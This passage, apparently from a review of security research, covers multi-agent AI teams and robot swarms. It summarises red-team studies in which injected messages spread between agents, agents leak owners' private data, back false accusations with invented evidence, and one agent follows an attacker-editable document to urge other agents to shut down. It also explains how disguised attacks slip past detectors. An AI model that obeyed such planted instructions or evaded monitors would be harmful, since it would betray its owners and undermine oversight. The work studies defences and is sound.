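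Accepting odd requests is a crude measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. A purchasing agent that refuses a strange but genuine request to cancel an order does harm, but one that asks a colleague to confirm the request may be doing its job well. The safety figures are probably too favourable. The researchers never sent the malicious instruction first to Atlas, whose authority the other agents respected, or to the agent that ran the robot, which was likely to carry it out at once. A real attacker would most like to reach those two agents. The models are also old, and the attacker had only twelve fixed messages and couldn't adapt them to the defences.

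### A message loose on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks, whereas simulated agents usually start with empty memories and no contacts. Each agent worked for a person and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and spend money. The agents ran on several models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5.

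In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message asking it to hand over private data about its owner's wallet and pass the request on to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the group, and each gave up the data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 language model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their limits on the number of actions they could take.

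In the epidemic model's terms, R was about 1, because each agent passed the message to one other. The number of agents handling it at any moment didn't grow, but nothing made it shrink either. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up by the same team (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), says such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but the original account supports only six.

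The follow-up also contrasts GPT-5's trouble on the platform with an earlier test in a simulated market, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. Because the two tests used different models as well as different settings, the comparison can't show that a network makes a resistant model vulnerable.

Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times agents may pass a message on. A limit of two would have cut the number of victims here from six to three, provided the platform could recognise the message each time. Recognising it gets harder when agents write their own versions. In another test, the attacker asked one agent to befriend a second and report back on it. The first agent wrote a friendly questionnaire that gave no sign of who had asked for it. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. To count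 the steps in such a case, the platform would need to record which message led to which, as CaMeL's labels do for data.

### Borrowed reputations and false witnesses

An attacker can also use honest agents' reputations. The researchers got one agent to post a false warning about another on the forum, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been asking about access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

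The platform already had a reputation system that restricted some tools for agents with low scores. It didn't help here, because the false warning came from an agent in good standing and the attacker never posted. The required 30-minute wait between posts didn't prevent a pile-on in the comments either.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test with six agents, each with its own email account and memory. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. In a follow-up test, one researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and told it that a certain person was dangerous. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list within minutes.

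Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules kept in an online document, which the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added to the document, Ash tried to get other agents to shut themselves down and removed people from the group's chat server. It also gave another agent the link and explained the rules, although nobody had told it to recruit anyone. This kind of infection is harder to clean up than a copied message, because the attacker can change the instructions at any time for every agent that has kept the link.

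Checking a claim with others can fail if the attacker controls them. On Microsoft's platform, three fake accounts with official-sounding names each told an agent about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. The accounts needed only ordinary registration, so this was a Sybil attack on trust rather than on a vote. Some agents refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential", but many complied. One of those that complied listed five of its contacts and summarised its private conversations with them, and another added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions.

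Agents can reach the right answer through a check that proves nothing. Two of Shapira and colleagues' agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. They rejected the claim, which was false, after asking that same account whether it was still their owner. A real impostor would also have said yes. The agents then congratulated each other on their caution, but their agreement made them no safer because both relied on the same faulty check. An independent check has to go through a person or channel that neither the sender nor the possible impostor controls.

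### Agents that warn one another

Protective habits can spread too. Microsoft Research found that a few agents began posting warnings about suspicious content, although nobody had told them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research doesn't report attack success rates from before and after the manifesto, so it is unclear how much protection it gave.

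Shapira and colleagues saw something similar between two agents called Doug and Mira. A researcher asked both to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira agreed. When the agents later discussed it, Doug warned Mira that the request fitted a pattern of attempts to probe their systems, and Mira decided to stop accepting such requests from that person. In another case, an agent refused to publish a fake system announcement designed to spread to other agents. It decoded the hidden part of the message, recognised what it would do and also refused several disguised versions. These are single cases, and Shapira and colleagues point out that an attack that fails once may succeed for somebody more persistent. For example, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

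Agents send warnings and false accusations through the same channels, so an agent that acts on every warning is easy to turn against an innocent colleague. Doug's warning was more credible than the forum post because Doug had received the same request and could describe it. A platform could require agents to attach the suspicious message, signed by its sender, to any warning about another agent. The agents that joined in the accusations on the forum would have had no such message to attach.

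## Tests of defences: spotting bad agents against limiting their powers

The agents on Microsoft's platform had to work out for themselves which other agents to believe. A designer can instead add a detector, a separate program that reads the team's messages, picks out the agent that seems compromised and cuts its links to the others. Or the designer can assume that someone will eventually fool an agent, and limit what a fooled agent can do. Researchers have tested both approaches on teams of language-model agents, but seldom in the same experiment.

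### How a detector picks out an agent

Most detectors work on the communication graph. They turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A trained program then combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours and scores how suspicious the agent looks. If the score crosses a threshold, the other agents stop receiving its messages. G-Safeguard, which later papers often use for comparison, works this way.

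Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, score influence instead. A separate language model compares each message with the recipient's next answer. It marks the link 1 if the message supported that answer, −1 if the two conflict and 0 if the message made little difference. The system then works backwards from the team's decision:

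1. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's decision and −1 if it doesn't.
2. In each earlier round, the system multiplies the mark on each link by the recipient's next score. The sender's score is the average of these products.
3. The system averages each agent's scores over all the rounds.
4. If an agent's average differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average, the system cuts off its messages.

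Suppose the purchasing team talks for two rounds. The quotes agent argues for Birch throughout, and the three honest agents stick to Alder. Each honest agent averages 1, and the quotes agent averages −1. It is 2 below the others, which exceeds the threshold, so the system cuts it off.

Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker to stand out too, with an unusually high score. Whether it does depends on how long the other agents resist. If all three honest agents switch to Birch after the first round, they average 0 and the quotes agent averages 1, a gap too small for the system to detect.

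In tests on multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o, the detector correctly identified the attacker 91% of the time in flat groups and 93% in hierarchies, compared with 87% and 89% for G-Safeguard. A flat group answered 89% of questions correctly without an attacker, 76% with one, and 86% with an attacker and the detector. A single agent scored 83%. The detector therefore preserved about half of the group's advantage over a single agent, while the attacked group without it did worse than a single agent. With the challenging and inspecting remedies, which had worked well on code for Huang and colleagues, the attacked flat group scored 80% and 81%, still below the single agent.

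### Messages that pass for honest

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, ICML 2026) argues that earlier tests made detection too easy. In those tests, the attackers often wrote persuasive speeches while the honest agents exchanged short remarks about the task. A detector trained on such attackers can tell the two groups apart without learning precisely what honest messages look like.

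Their theorem shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a detector accepts any message that scores zero or more, every honest message scores at least γ, and moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d. Then the detector must accept every message whose embedding is within γ/L of an honest one's. If γ is 0.6 and L is 2, it accepts anything within 0.3. Training that pushes honest scores further above zero increases this distance, unless it also makes the score more sensitive to small changes.

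Zhang and colleagues tried three disguised attacks, because the theorem doesn't show that a harmful message can fit inside the band. Two kept the attacker's messages close to honest ones, and the third made honest agents disagree so that their messages spread out. An obvious attacker's messages were 0.236 from honest ones on average, and the disguised attackers' were 0.156 to 0.205 away. But messages from honest agents who disagreed during the disguised attacks were 0.152 to 0.239 apart, so a detector strict enough to catch the attackers would silence these honest agents too.

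The table shows how accurately teams running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. GUARDIAN is a detector that also tracks how messages change over time.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Disguised attacks, average | Most damaging of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% | 39% | 21% |
| G-Safeguard | 68% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
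| GUARDIAN | 67% | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| Confidence filter | 68% | 62% | 53% | 47% |

G-Safeguard made almost no difference against an attacker already in disguise, and GUARDIAN made results worse. A detector can do this when it cuts off honest agents. The tests covered nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Teams under disguised attack did worse with GUARDIAN than with no defence in seven combinations, and worse with G-Safeguard than with no defence in three.

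The detectors still helped somewhat, because attackers had to disguise their attacks to evade them, and disguise weakens an attack. The most damaging attack left accuracy at 21% without a defence and at 30% with either detector.

Zhang and colleagues' confidence filter drops messages when the probabilities the model gave to its own words suggest it was unsure. The filter did best in all nine combinations under disguised attack. However, none of these attackers tried to evade it, and Ju and colleagues' trained insider largely got past a similar filter. The confidence filter also needs data from inside every agent, as Zheng and colleagues' classifier does.

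Both kinds of evidence become weaker as honest agents start repeating the attacker's claims. Without filtering, the confidence measure's score for telling attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 to 0.55 over three rounds, presumably on the usual scale, where 0.5 is random guessing. More links between agents speed this up. By the last round, attacks succeeded 16% of the time in a random network with a tenth of the possible links and 48% in a fully linked one. A detector therefore has to act early, when it has seen the fewest messages.

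### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

An attacker can also keep trying. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares defences for single agents that use tools, partly in simulation. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector cut the success rate of single disguised attempts from 62.8% to 6.6%. But when the attacker had up to 25 attempts, every attack eventually succeeded and did as much harm as with no defence.

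The simulation assumes that such defences weaken with repeated attempts, which accounts for part of that result. But even if the defences never weakened, 25 independent attempts, each with a 6.6% chance of success, would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fixed policy checks outside the model did much better. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, the persistent attacker averaged 0.23 against these checks and 6.69 with no defence. An attacker who controlled the model outright averaged 0.69 against the checks and 10 with no defence. Adding detectors reduced the success rate of single attempts to 0.3%, but attacks through a compromised model succeeded as often as before, and the agent completed 4.5% less of its ordinary work.

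*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests policy checks in a team of four agents. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator approves or rejects it, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records. Before acting, the executor can check that the approval has a signed, single-use token for this task, and that a separate list permits the action on that data. Of the 60 test tasks, 24 were unsafe.

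The researchers measured two rates. The **judgment bypass rate** is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attacker skipped or fooled the validator's review. The **unsafe action rate** is the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out.

The researchers then replaced the validator with a compromised program that forged approvals and held the signing key, so the bypass rate was 100% by design. The unsafe action rate was also 100% without the executor's checks, and zero with them. On its own, the list stopped every unsafe action, but the token stopped none because the attacker could sign its own forgeries. A token would still be useful against an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that case.

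The result of zero depends on the list being right. One version of the list copied the researchers' grading labels. They wrote the other by hand without using the labels, and it matched them on all 60 tasks, but the same group had written the tasks. A purchasing company's list would probably be less exact. If it allowed payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers, a false invoice for $400 from one of them would pass.

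A second attack used a forged approval planted in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator was not compromised this time and never approved an unsafe task, but the forged approvals led it to reject 49% of the safe ones. Adding a detector, a language-model call that removed forged approvals before the validator read them, cut this to 7%. Without the forgeries as a warning sign, the validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor blocked them by checking its permission list.

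### Four measures in one team

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared both families in a six-agent team that analyses financial documents. They tested 14 kinds of prompt injection with 50 texts each, and grouped them by how they enter: through the user's request, through a tool's output, through messages between agents, or through the orchestrator that hands out the work. At the start, the agents had only written instructions to refuse improper requests. The researchers then added four measures:

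- **Signed messages** carry a record of where their content came from, and agents set unsigned ones aside.
- **Filters** at every agent's boundary check the format and length of messages and look for hidden instructions.
- **Role-limited tools** let each agent use only the tools for its own job.
- **A traffic monitor** looks for unusual patterns in who writes to whom.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column weights all 14 kinds equally.

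| Measures in place | User's request | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Traffic monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

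Paul and Nandy report the 4.2%, but their figures for the four groups give 3.2%. With either figure, the measures worked far better together than separately, because each covers entry points that others leave open.

Used alone, filters helped most and role-limited tools helped least. The attackers aimed to leak data, skip compliance checks and corrupt results as well as misuse tools. Role limits blocked every attempt to gain extra powers that Paul and Nandy observed, but they don't cover false answers. A success rate that counts all these outcomes alike doesn't measure how much harm the limits prevented, so the result favours detection less than it seems to.

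The result for signed messages is harder to explain, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction still holds its key and its next message carries a valid signature. Safin and colleagues' token failed for this reason. The record of where the content came from may have contributed more to the result than the signature did.

The measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The filters' 2.3% false alarm rate could be more of a nuisance than the delay. If that rate applies to each message independently, a job with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm about 29% of the time.

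The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old. Each attack's figure is for the model that did worst. The researchers refined the attack texts to get past the written instructions, but then kept them fixed. An attacker who could adapt to the four measures would probably do better than 4.2%.

### Following an attack to its outcome

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens after an attack gets past its first obstacle. Its benchmark has 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in each pair have the same goal, agents and tools, but in one a participant misuses something it is allowed to publish or send. The agents communicate through one of three protocols: A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) or the Bot Coordination Service (BCS).

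In one finance task, an agent has to find out whether a batch of payments has approval. A malicious service describes itself misleadingly, and the agent may choose it as the source. The agent that handles the payments might then believe the service's answer and prepare the batch, or check the records and hold it. The benchmark uses four measures to separate these steps:

- **Task completion rate:** the share of pairs in which both versions finish with a result that the researchers can assess.
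- **Attack success rate:** among completed pairs, the share in which the attack works at the protocol step it targets, such as the agent choosing the wrong service.
- **Protocol-to-task consequence rate:** among those local successes, the share that change the task's outcome or cause other harm.
- **Audit-F1:** how accurately an auditor names the responsible agent from the records. The score falls if the auditor misses a culprit or accuses an innocent agent.

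The local success rate often exceeded 90%, but the share of those successes that had consequences ranged from 7.1% to 100%. With GPT-5.6 Terra on ANP, attacks that gave a message more authority than it deserved succeeded locally 89.1% of the time, and 12.6% of those successes had consequences. Attacks that redirected messages succeeded locally 56.7% of the time, but 92.7% of those successes had consequences. Multiplying the rates suggests that the first kind of attack harmed roughly 11% of runs and the second roughly 53%, so a test that measured only local success would have ranked them in the wrong order.

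The researchers also tested a guard on the finance tasks, with agents running on MiniMax-M3. The guard checks whether a message's sender has authority for the proposed use, and uses a language model if the records don't settle the question. It can reject the message or restrict its use, for example by letting an agent read a result but not treat it as permission to pay. The restriction stays with the information when agents pass it on, as CaMeL's labels do.

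| Finance tasks, average of the three protocols | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs completed | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Local attack success | 86.1% | 53.8% |
| Local successes with consequences | 65.5% | 31.2% |

Together, the last two rows imply that the share of completed runs that ended in harm fell from over half to about a sixth.

The clearest case of containment was the attack on message authority over ANP. With the guard, the attack still succeeded locally in 92.9% of completed runs, but none of those successes caused harm. The sample is small, as the percentages are consistent with 13 local successes in 14 completed pairs with the guard and 15 in 15 without it. Only two of the 15 successes without the guard caused harm, so its restrictions can have prevented at most about two harmful outcomes here.

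The guard stopped all redirected messages on BCS, where a central service controls routing. On ANP it halved the local success rate of these messages, but every remaining attack still had consequences. In BCS tasks where an agent misstated its abilities, the guard eliminated the consequences but reduced completion from 100% to 76.7%, a large loss for honest users.

Good records mattered as much for assigning blame. The auditor's average Audit-F1 was 29.7% using only the protocols' own logs. It rose to 95.5% when the records also linked each choice of agent to the message that followed, the agent that used that message and the result. Finding the agent responsible is a separate problem from stopping the attack, but an operator needs to know which agent it is to remove or repair it.

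### What a success rate counts

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of language-model teams. Of these, 44 were mainly evaluations, and 13 of the 44 calculated their own attack success rate. These 13 counted different events, so equal percentages may describe quite different risks.

The figures in this section also count different things, so they can't be used to rank the three defences. Paul and Nandy's 4.2% counts agents that acted outside their permitted scope. Safin and colleagues' zero counts unsafe tasks that the executor carried out. Liu and colleagues' 53.8% counts successes at one protocol step, most of which did no harm. Other benchmarks use different measures too. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts a direct prompt injection as successful when an agent calls the tool that the attacker named.

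A failed attack can be equally ambiguous. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts attempts by whether the model refused, started and then stopped, complied but was blocked by the surrounding software, or gave the attacker what it wanted. Attacks could succeed equally often today against a system that relies on the model's refusals and one that relies on outside blocks, but a more persuasive attacker would threaten the first system far more.

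Few evaluations show whether using a team of agents made the attack worse. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations where a comparison with a single agent would make sense, but only six included one. Neither Paul and Nandy nor Safin and colleagues made this comparison in their tests. Their defences may work well, but the results can't show whether a single agent with the same tools would have needed them less.

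Of the 44 evaluations, 42 also fixed the team's membership in advance, and the other two only let agents create helpers under the same administrator. In an open marketplace, if a detector cut off an attacker's agent, the attacker could register another with a clean history. Limits on authority depend less on recognising the new agent, but somebody still has to decide which powers to give it, and the measured rates leave out mistakes in that decision.

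### Repair after the compromise

Cutting off the quotes agent wouldn't undo what it had already done. The budget agent might have saved the false prices, the orders agent might be working from a plan based on them, and a helper might still hold a token that the quotes agent passed on. To recover, the operator has to find everything that came from the compromised agent, cancel the authority it handed out, correct the stored information and check that the system is safe again. Yang and colleagues' review found that researchers test recovery less directly than they test prevention and containment.

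Scheduled recovery is easier in PBFT than it would be for the four purchasing agents, because PBFT's replicas hold identical data. The purchasing agents do different jobs, and each may remember things that no other agent has recorded.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to repair a team's discussion. A detector marks suspicious agents, and a trained model traces their influence through messages, memories and tool results. Another model identifies where the harm began. The system corrects that source, for example by cleaning a memory or rerunning a tool, and has the downstream agents redo their work in order.

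The researchers let agents running on GPT-4o mini talk for three rounds before applying the defence. In randomly linked teams, the share of compromised agents fell from 48.3% to 7.3% after attacks through tools and from 45.7% to 7.7% after attacks through memory. With G-Safeguard, 25.3% of agents remained compromised after tool attacks and 18.3% after memory attacks.

Repair also preserved more of the team's work than cutting links did. When Yan and colleagues replaced repair with cutting and left the rest of the system unchanged, the share of tasks that the team completed without the attack succeeding fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for memory attacks. The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks for each type of attack, in which case the drops would be six tasks and five tasks. The trained model learned from simulated attacks whose paths the researchers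 already knew, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to trace.

It is also unclear how long such a repair lasts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers up to April 2026 and finds no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. A purchasing team could pass every test in the survey and still have a supplier's instruction in its memory that could affect next month's order.

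## Simulations and prototypes with robots that can be captured

The permission checks in the previous experiments worked because a compromised agent could do harm only through something outside itself, such as a database. A robot has its own motors, so someone who captures and reprograms one can drive it into a shelf without going through any other machine.

Robots can do serious damage even by accident. In July 2021, three robots collided in a warehouse of the British online supermarket Ocado and started a fire (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). About 800 staff had to leave the building (London Fire Brigade, 2021, *Warehouse fire*). *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gandhi, 2024) puts the damage at £35 million.

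### Why voting doesn't protect a robot team

PBFT, the replication protocol that outvotes compromised machines, could in principle run several copies of a robot's control software and act only on commands that enough copies support. Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *RoboRebound* that there is no good place to put the copies. If they are all on the robot, whoever captures it can compromise them all. If they are on other robots, their votes have to arrive by short-range radio while the robots are moving. A robot may need new motor commands several times a second, so a brief loss of contact could make it crash even without an attack.

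Outvoting a captured robot doesn't stop its wheels, either. The other robots may all agree to ignore its messages while it drives into them.

A captured robot can also do harm by sending false information. Gandhi and colleagues simulated 125 robots travelling together through a grid of obstacles to a destination. Each robot steered partly by the positions its neighbours reported. Ten compromised robots impersonated others and reported false positions that made the way ahead look blocked. The uncompromised robots stayed away from the destination to avoid hitting robots that weren't there. This affected even robots that never received the false reports, because they kept clear of neighbours that had received them.

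The 3f+1 rule, by which 125 robots could tolerate 41 compromised ones in a vote, doesn't apply here because these robots weren't voting on one another's positions. Discarding the most extreme reports, as in averaging consensus, wouldn't be safe, because a robot that ignores the nearest reported obstacle may run into a real one.

Gandhi and colleagues then examined 34 published protocols for robot teams and found a version of the same weakness in all of them. In each, the group acts on information from individual robots that the other robots often can't check. For example, one compromised robot could send a search party the wrong way or open a gap in a guarded perimeter by falsely reporting where intruders are.

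### Checking a machine by replaying its log

Gandhi and colleagues' defence, RoboRebound, lets each robot act immediately and has other robots check its actions afterwards. The checking method comes from *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for computers that exchange messages over the internet.

In PeerReview, every computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. For each entry, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the entry and the previous hash combined, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The computer signs its latest hash and attaches it to each message. If it later shows a log that doesn't match a hash it signed, the mismatch proves that it altered the log. A computer also can't get away with showing different logs to different computers, because the signed hashes from those logs won't fit into a single chain.

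Each computer has a few others as its witnesses. They collect its log and run a correct copy of its software on the same inputs. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the computer has broken the rules, and anyone can repeat the check using the signed log. The method works only if at least one witness of a compromised computer is honest and the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

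PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected an honest computer. Haeberlen and colleagues say this isn't enough where the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. If a computer stays silent, the others can only suspect it and stop communicating with it until it answers.

A captured robot creates two further problems. It can report false sensor readings to justify its actions, for example a strong wind from the right to explain a move to the left. It can also keep driving after the other robots stop communicating with it.

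### What RoboRebound adds

RoboRebound solves both problems with two small trusted chips on each robot. The sensor chip sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the actuator chip sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. Their programs are fixed, so an attacker who reprograms the main computer can't change them. Like the trusted counters that reduce the number of replicas in agreement protocols, the chips do little themselves but make the other machines' checks much more effective.

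The system works as follows:

1. The sensor chip passes each reading to the main computer and adds it to a chain of hashes. The actuator chip keeps a second chain for motor commands and radio messages. The main computer stores the full log.
2. Every four seconds in the experiments, the robot asks nearby robots for an audit. It sends them its recent log, a saved copy of its state at the start of that log, and codes from both chips that authenticate the hashes.
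3. Each auditor recomputes the hashes. If the main computer has changed, invented or left out an entry, they won't match the chips' codes.
4. The auditor replays the log on a correct copy of the control software. The motor commands and messages must be exactly those that the software would have produced.
5. If everything matches, the auditor's actuator chip issues a token naming both robots and the time of the request. If not, the auditor ignores the request.
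6. The audited robot's actuator chip counts the tokens that haven't expired. If there are fewer than f+1, it puts the robot into a safe mode, for instance by cutting off the motors.

At most f robots are compromised, so at least one of any f+1 tokens comes from an honest auditor. A captured robot can't escape by refusing audits or driving out of range, because its tokens then expire. This is stricter than PeerReview, where a node that doesn't respond is only suspected.

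The tokens also remove the need to settle accusations. A compromised auditor can refuse to issue a token to an honest robot, but the robot can ask another neighbour. With f = 3, it needs four tokens, so it may have to ask seven neighbours in case three of them are compromised and refuse.

### How far a captured robot can get

Gandhi and colleagues call their guarantee bounded-time interaction, meaning that a compromised robot can misbehave for only a limited time before its own actuator chip disables it. The limit is the lifetime of a token, because an attacker gets the most time by starting just after the robot has collected fresh tokens. An earlier guarantee, bounded-time recovery, promises correct outputs within a deadline. Bounded-time interaction requires physically stopping the robot rather than getting other machines to ignore it.

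Tokens must last longer than the four seconds between audits, since an audit takes time to finish. The paper doesn't give their lifetime, so four seconds is a minimum. Gandhi and colleagues put the top speed of Ocado's robots at 8 metres per second. A captured robot at that speed would travel at least

8 m/s × 4 s = 32 m

before shutting down, and further if it coasts. To be sure of avoiding a collision, the team would need more than 32 metres between a captured robot and anything it could hit. If an honest robot were coming towards it at the same speed and didn't react, the gap would have to be over 64 metres.

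BBC's *The Ocado robot swarms that pack your shopping* gives a lower top speed of 4 metres per second, which halves these distances. But it also says the robots pass within 5 millimetres of one another, so at either speed the guarantee couldn't prevent a collision in such a warehouse. It would only limit how long the captured robot could keep causing damage. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes the warehouse's ordinary protection, which is to clear each robot to move to a particular location. A captured robot could ignore that clearance.

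Auditing more often, such as every second, would cut the minimum distance at a speed of 8 metres per second to 8 metres. Judging by the overhead that Gandhi and colleagues measured, auditing every second would use about two-thirds of the actuator chip's processing capacity.

A designer could also have the actuator chip enforce a speed limit. RoboRebound's chip doesn't do this and forwards any motor command while the tokens last. A limit of half a metre per second would keep a robot from covering more than 2 metres in four seconds, but it would also make honest robots very slow.

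Bounded-time interaction works better for a moving flock than for a crowded warehouse. In a flock, false position reports distort the formation, but once the compromised robot is disabled, the others can return to their course.

### Results and cost

Gandhi and colleagues tested this with 25 simulated robots. An attacker took over one of them after 15 seconds and used it to send false positions. Without RoboRebound, the attack was still keeping the others away from the destination when the simulation ended at 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot disturbed the formation briefly before its tokens expired, and the others ended up in roughly the same place as with no attack. The researchers present this as an illustration, since one simple attack can't show how the system would do against a cleverer one.

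They also built the chips into a wheeled robot, but used it only to measure whether the chips were fast enough. They ran the attack only in simulation.

| Cost for each robot | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Two trusted chips | About €3.16 each |
| Programs on the chips | 106 and 145 lines of code |
| Actuator chip's worst-case load | 17% of its capacity |
| Sensor chip's worst-case load | 6% of its capacity |
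| Growth of the log | About 0.8 kilobytes per second |

The load figures assume f = 3 and ten neighbours within range. The short programs matter because the guarantee depends on the chips having no exploitable bugs, and an engineer can check 145 lines thoroughly.

Radio traffic rises the most. Sending the log to four auditors takes about 26 kilobits per second, well over a hundred times as much as the flock's position messages, but still a light load for the simulated wireless link. As flocks grew to 324 robots at a fixed spacing, the traffic per robot rose at first and then stayed roughly constant, because each robot exchanges messages only with those in range.

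### Where the guarantee stops

Gandhi and colleagues assume that the attacker can reprogram a captured robot but has no time to alter its hardware. Someone with a soldering iron could replace the chips or wire around them. Extracting a chip's secrets takes much better equipment but would do far more damage, because all the chips in a team share the same master key. An attacker with that key could work out the key for each mission and forge tokens for every captured robot. Each chip accepts a master key only once, so the owner would have to replace every chip in the team.

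The sensor chip proves what a sensor measured, but the measurement may still be wrong. If an attacker broadcasts a false satellite-navigation signal, the robot logs the false position, steers by it and passes every audit. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same gap in PeerReview, using the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Jamming, a cruder form of interference, brought down 46 drones during a show in Hong Kong, according to a news report cited in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026).

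The protection fails entirely if the number of captured robots exceeds the fault limit, f. With f = 3, five captured robots could each collect four tokens from the other four and keep moving indefinitely without an honest robot seeing their logs.

A higher f makes it harder for honest robots to stay active, because each needs more auditors within range. A robot that loses contact for too long shuts down even if nothing is wrong with it. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that captured robots could surround an honest one to cut it off, although they think radio would usually reach past them. Jamming the radio for longer than a token's lifetime would disable the whole team.

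No honest robot shut down in the simulations, but these robots were travelling as a group. Robots that spread out to search a building would probably lose contact more often. The shutdown also has to be safe for the type of robot. Cutting the motors may be safe for a wheeled robot, but a drone would need a simple backup controller to land it.

Replay requires deterministic control software, and chips this cheap would have difficulty handling data-heavy sensors such as laser scanners. An audit also can't detect a captured robot until it misbehaves.

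### Letting robots check what others see

Comparing several robots' readings can expose a false reading that would pass a replay. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve small camera robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable. Each robot stakes some of its reputation points on every report. Once the stakes on a proposed answer pass two-thirds of the points available for it, a stake-weighted majority decides whether to accept it. Robots in the minority lose their stakes to the majority, so persistent liars gradually lose influence.

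Up to four robots acted as attackers that lied, withheld reports, did both or obstructed the others. The group never agreed on a wrong answer in 200 real-robot trials, 160 of which included attackers. One or two attackers delayed agreement by less than 50%, but three or four delayed it much more.

Under the 3f+1 rule, a group of twelve robots can tolerate at most three attackers. In 5 of 400 longer simulation runs, all with four attackers, the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the reputation points. With four attackers, one honest robot's mistake can be enough to change the decision.

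Three or four attackers could form a wall with their bodies in front of the landmark, which delayed agreement as much as the worst attack through messages. These attackers also lost reputation more slowly than robots that both lied and withheld reports. Pacheco and colleagues call physical attacks an open problem. RoboRebound should catch the robots in such a wall if the correct software would have told them to move on, so the two approaches address different weaknesses.

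Some of the same researchers have since let robots vote to expel one another. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a group removes any robot that appears as a suspect on at least half of the voters' lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a set number of acceptable sensor readings.

In one simulation, two malicious robots joined an honest group of twelve every time the group expelled a member. When newcomers needed only one acceptable reading to vote, the malicious robots took over and expelled honest ones. When newcomers needed ten, malicious robots still made up as much as 80% of the group, but their share fell below a third after the researchers stopped adding them for the last 15 minutes.

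The group also expelled honest robots, especially when attackers kept their false readings close to the average. Black and white floor tiles lay in clusters, so honest robots in different places got different readings, and an accurate reading could look false.

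## The record of systems in service

In the robot experiments, the researchers chose how many robots to compromise. Nobody sets that number for a system in service, so its designer has to estimate how likely an attacker is to exceed the fault limit. That likelihood depends heavily on whether agents fail separately or together.

Suppose seven agents run an agreement protocol such as PBFT, which lets them tolerate two compromised members. Each has a 5% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that three or more fall in the same year is

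1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.4%

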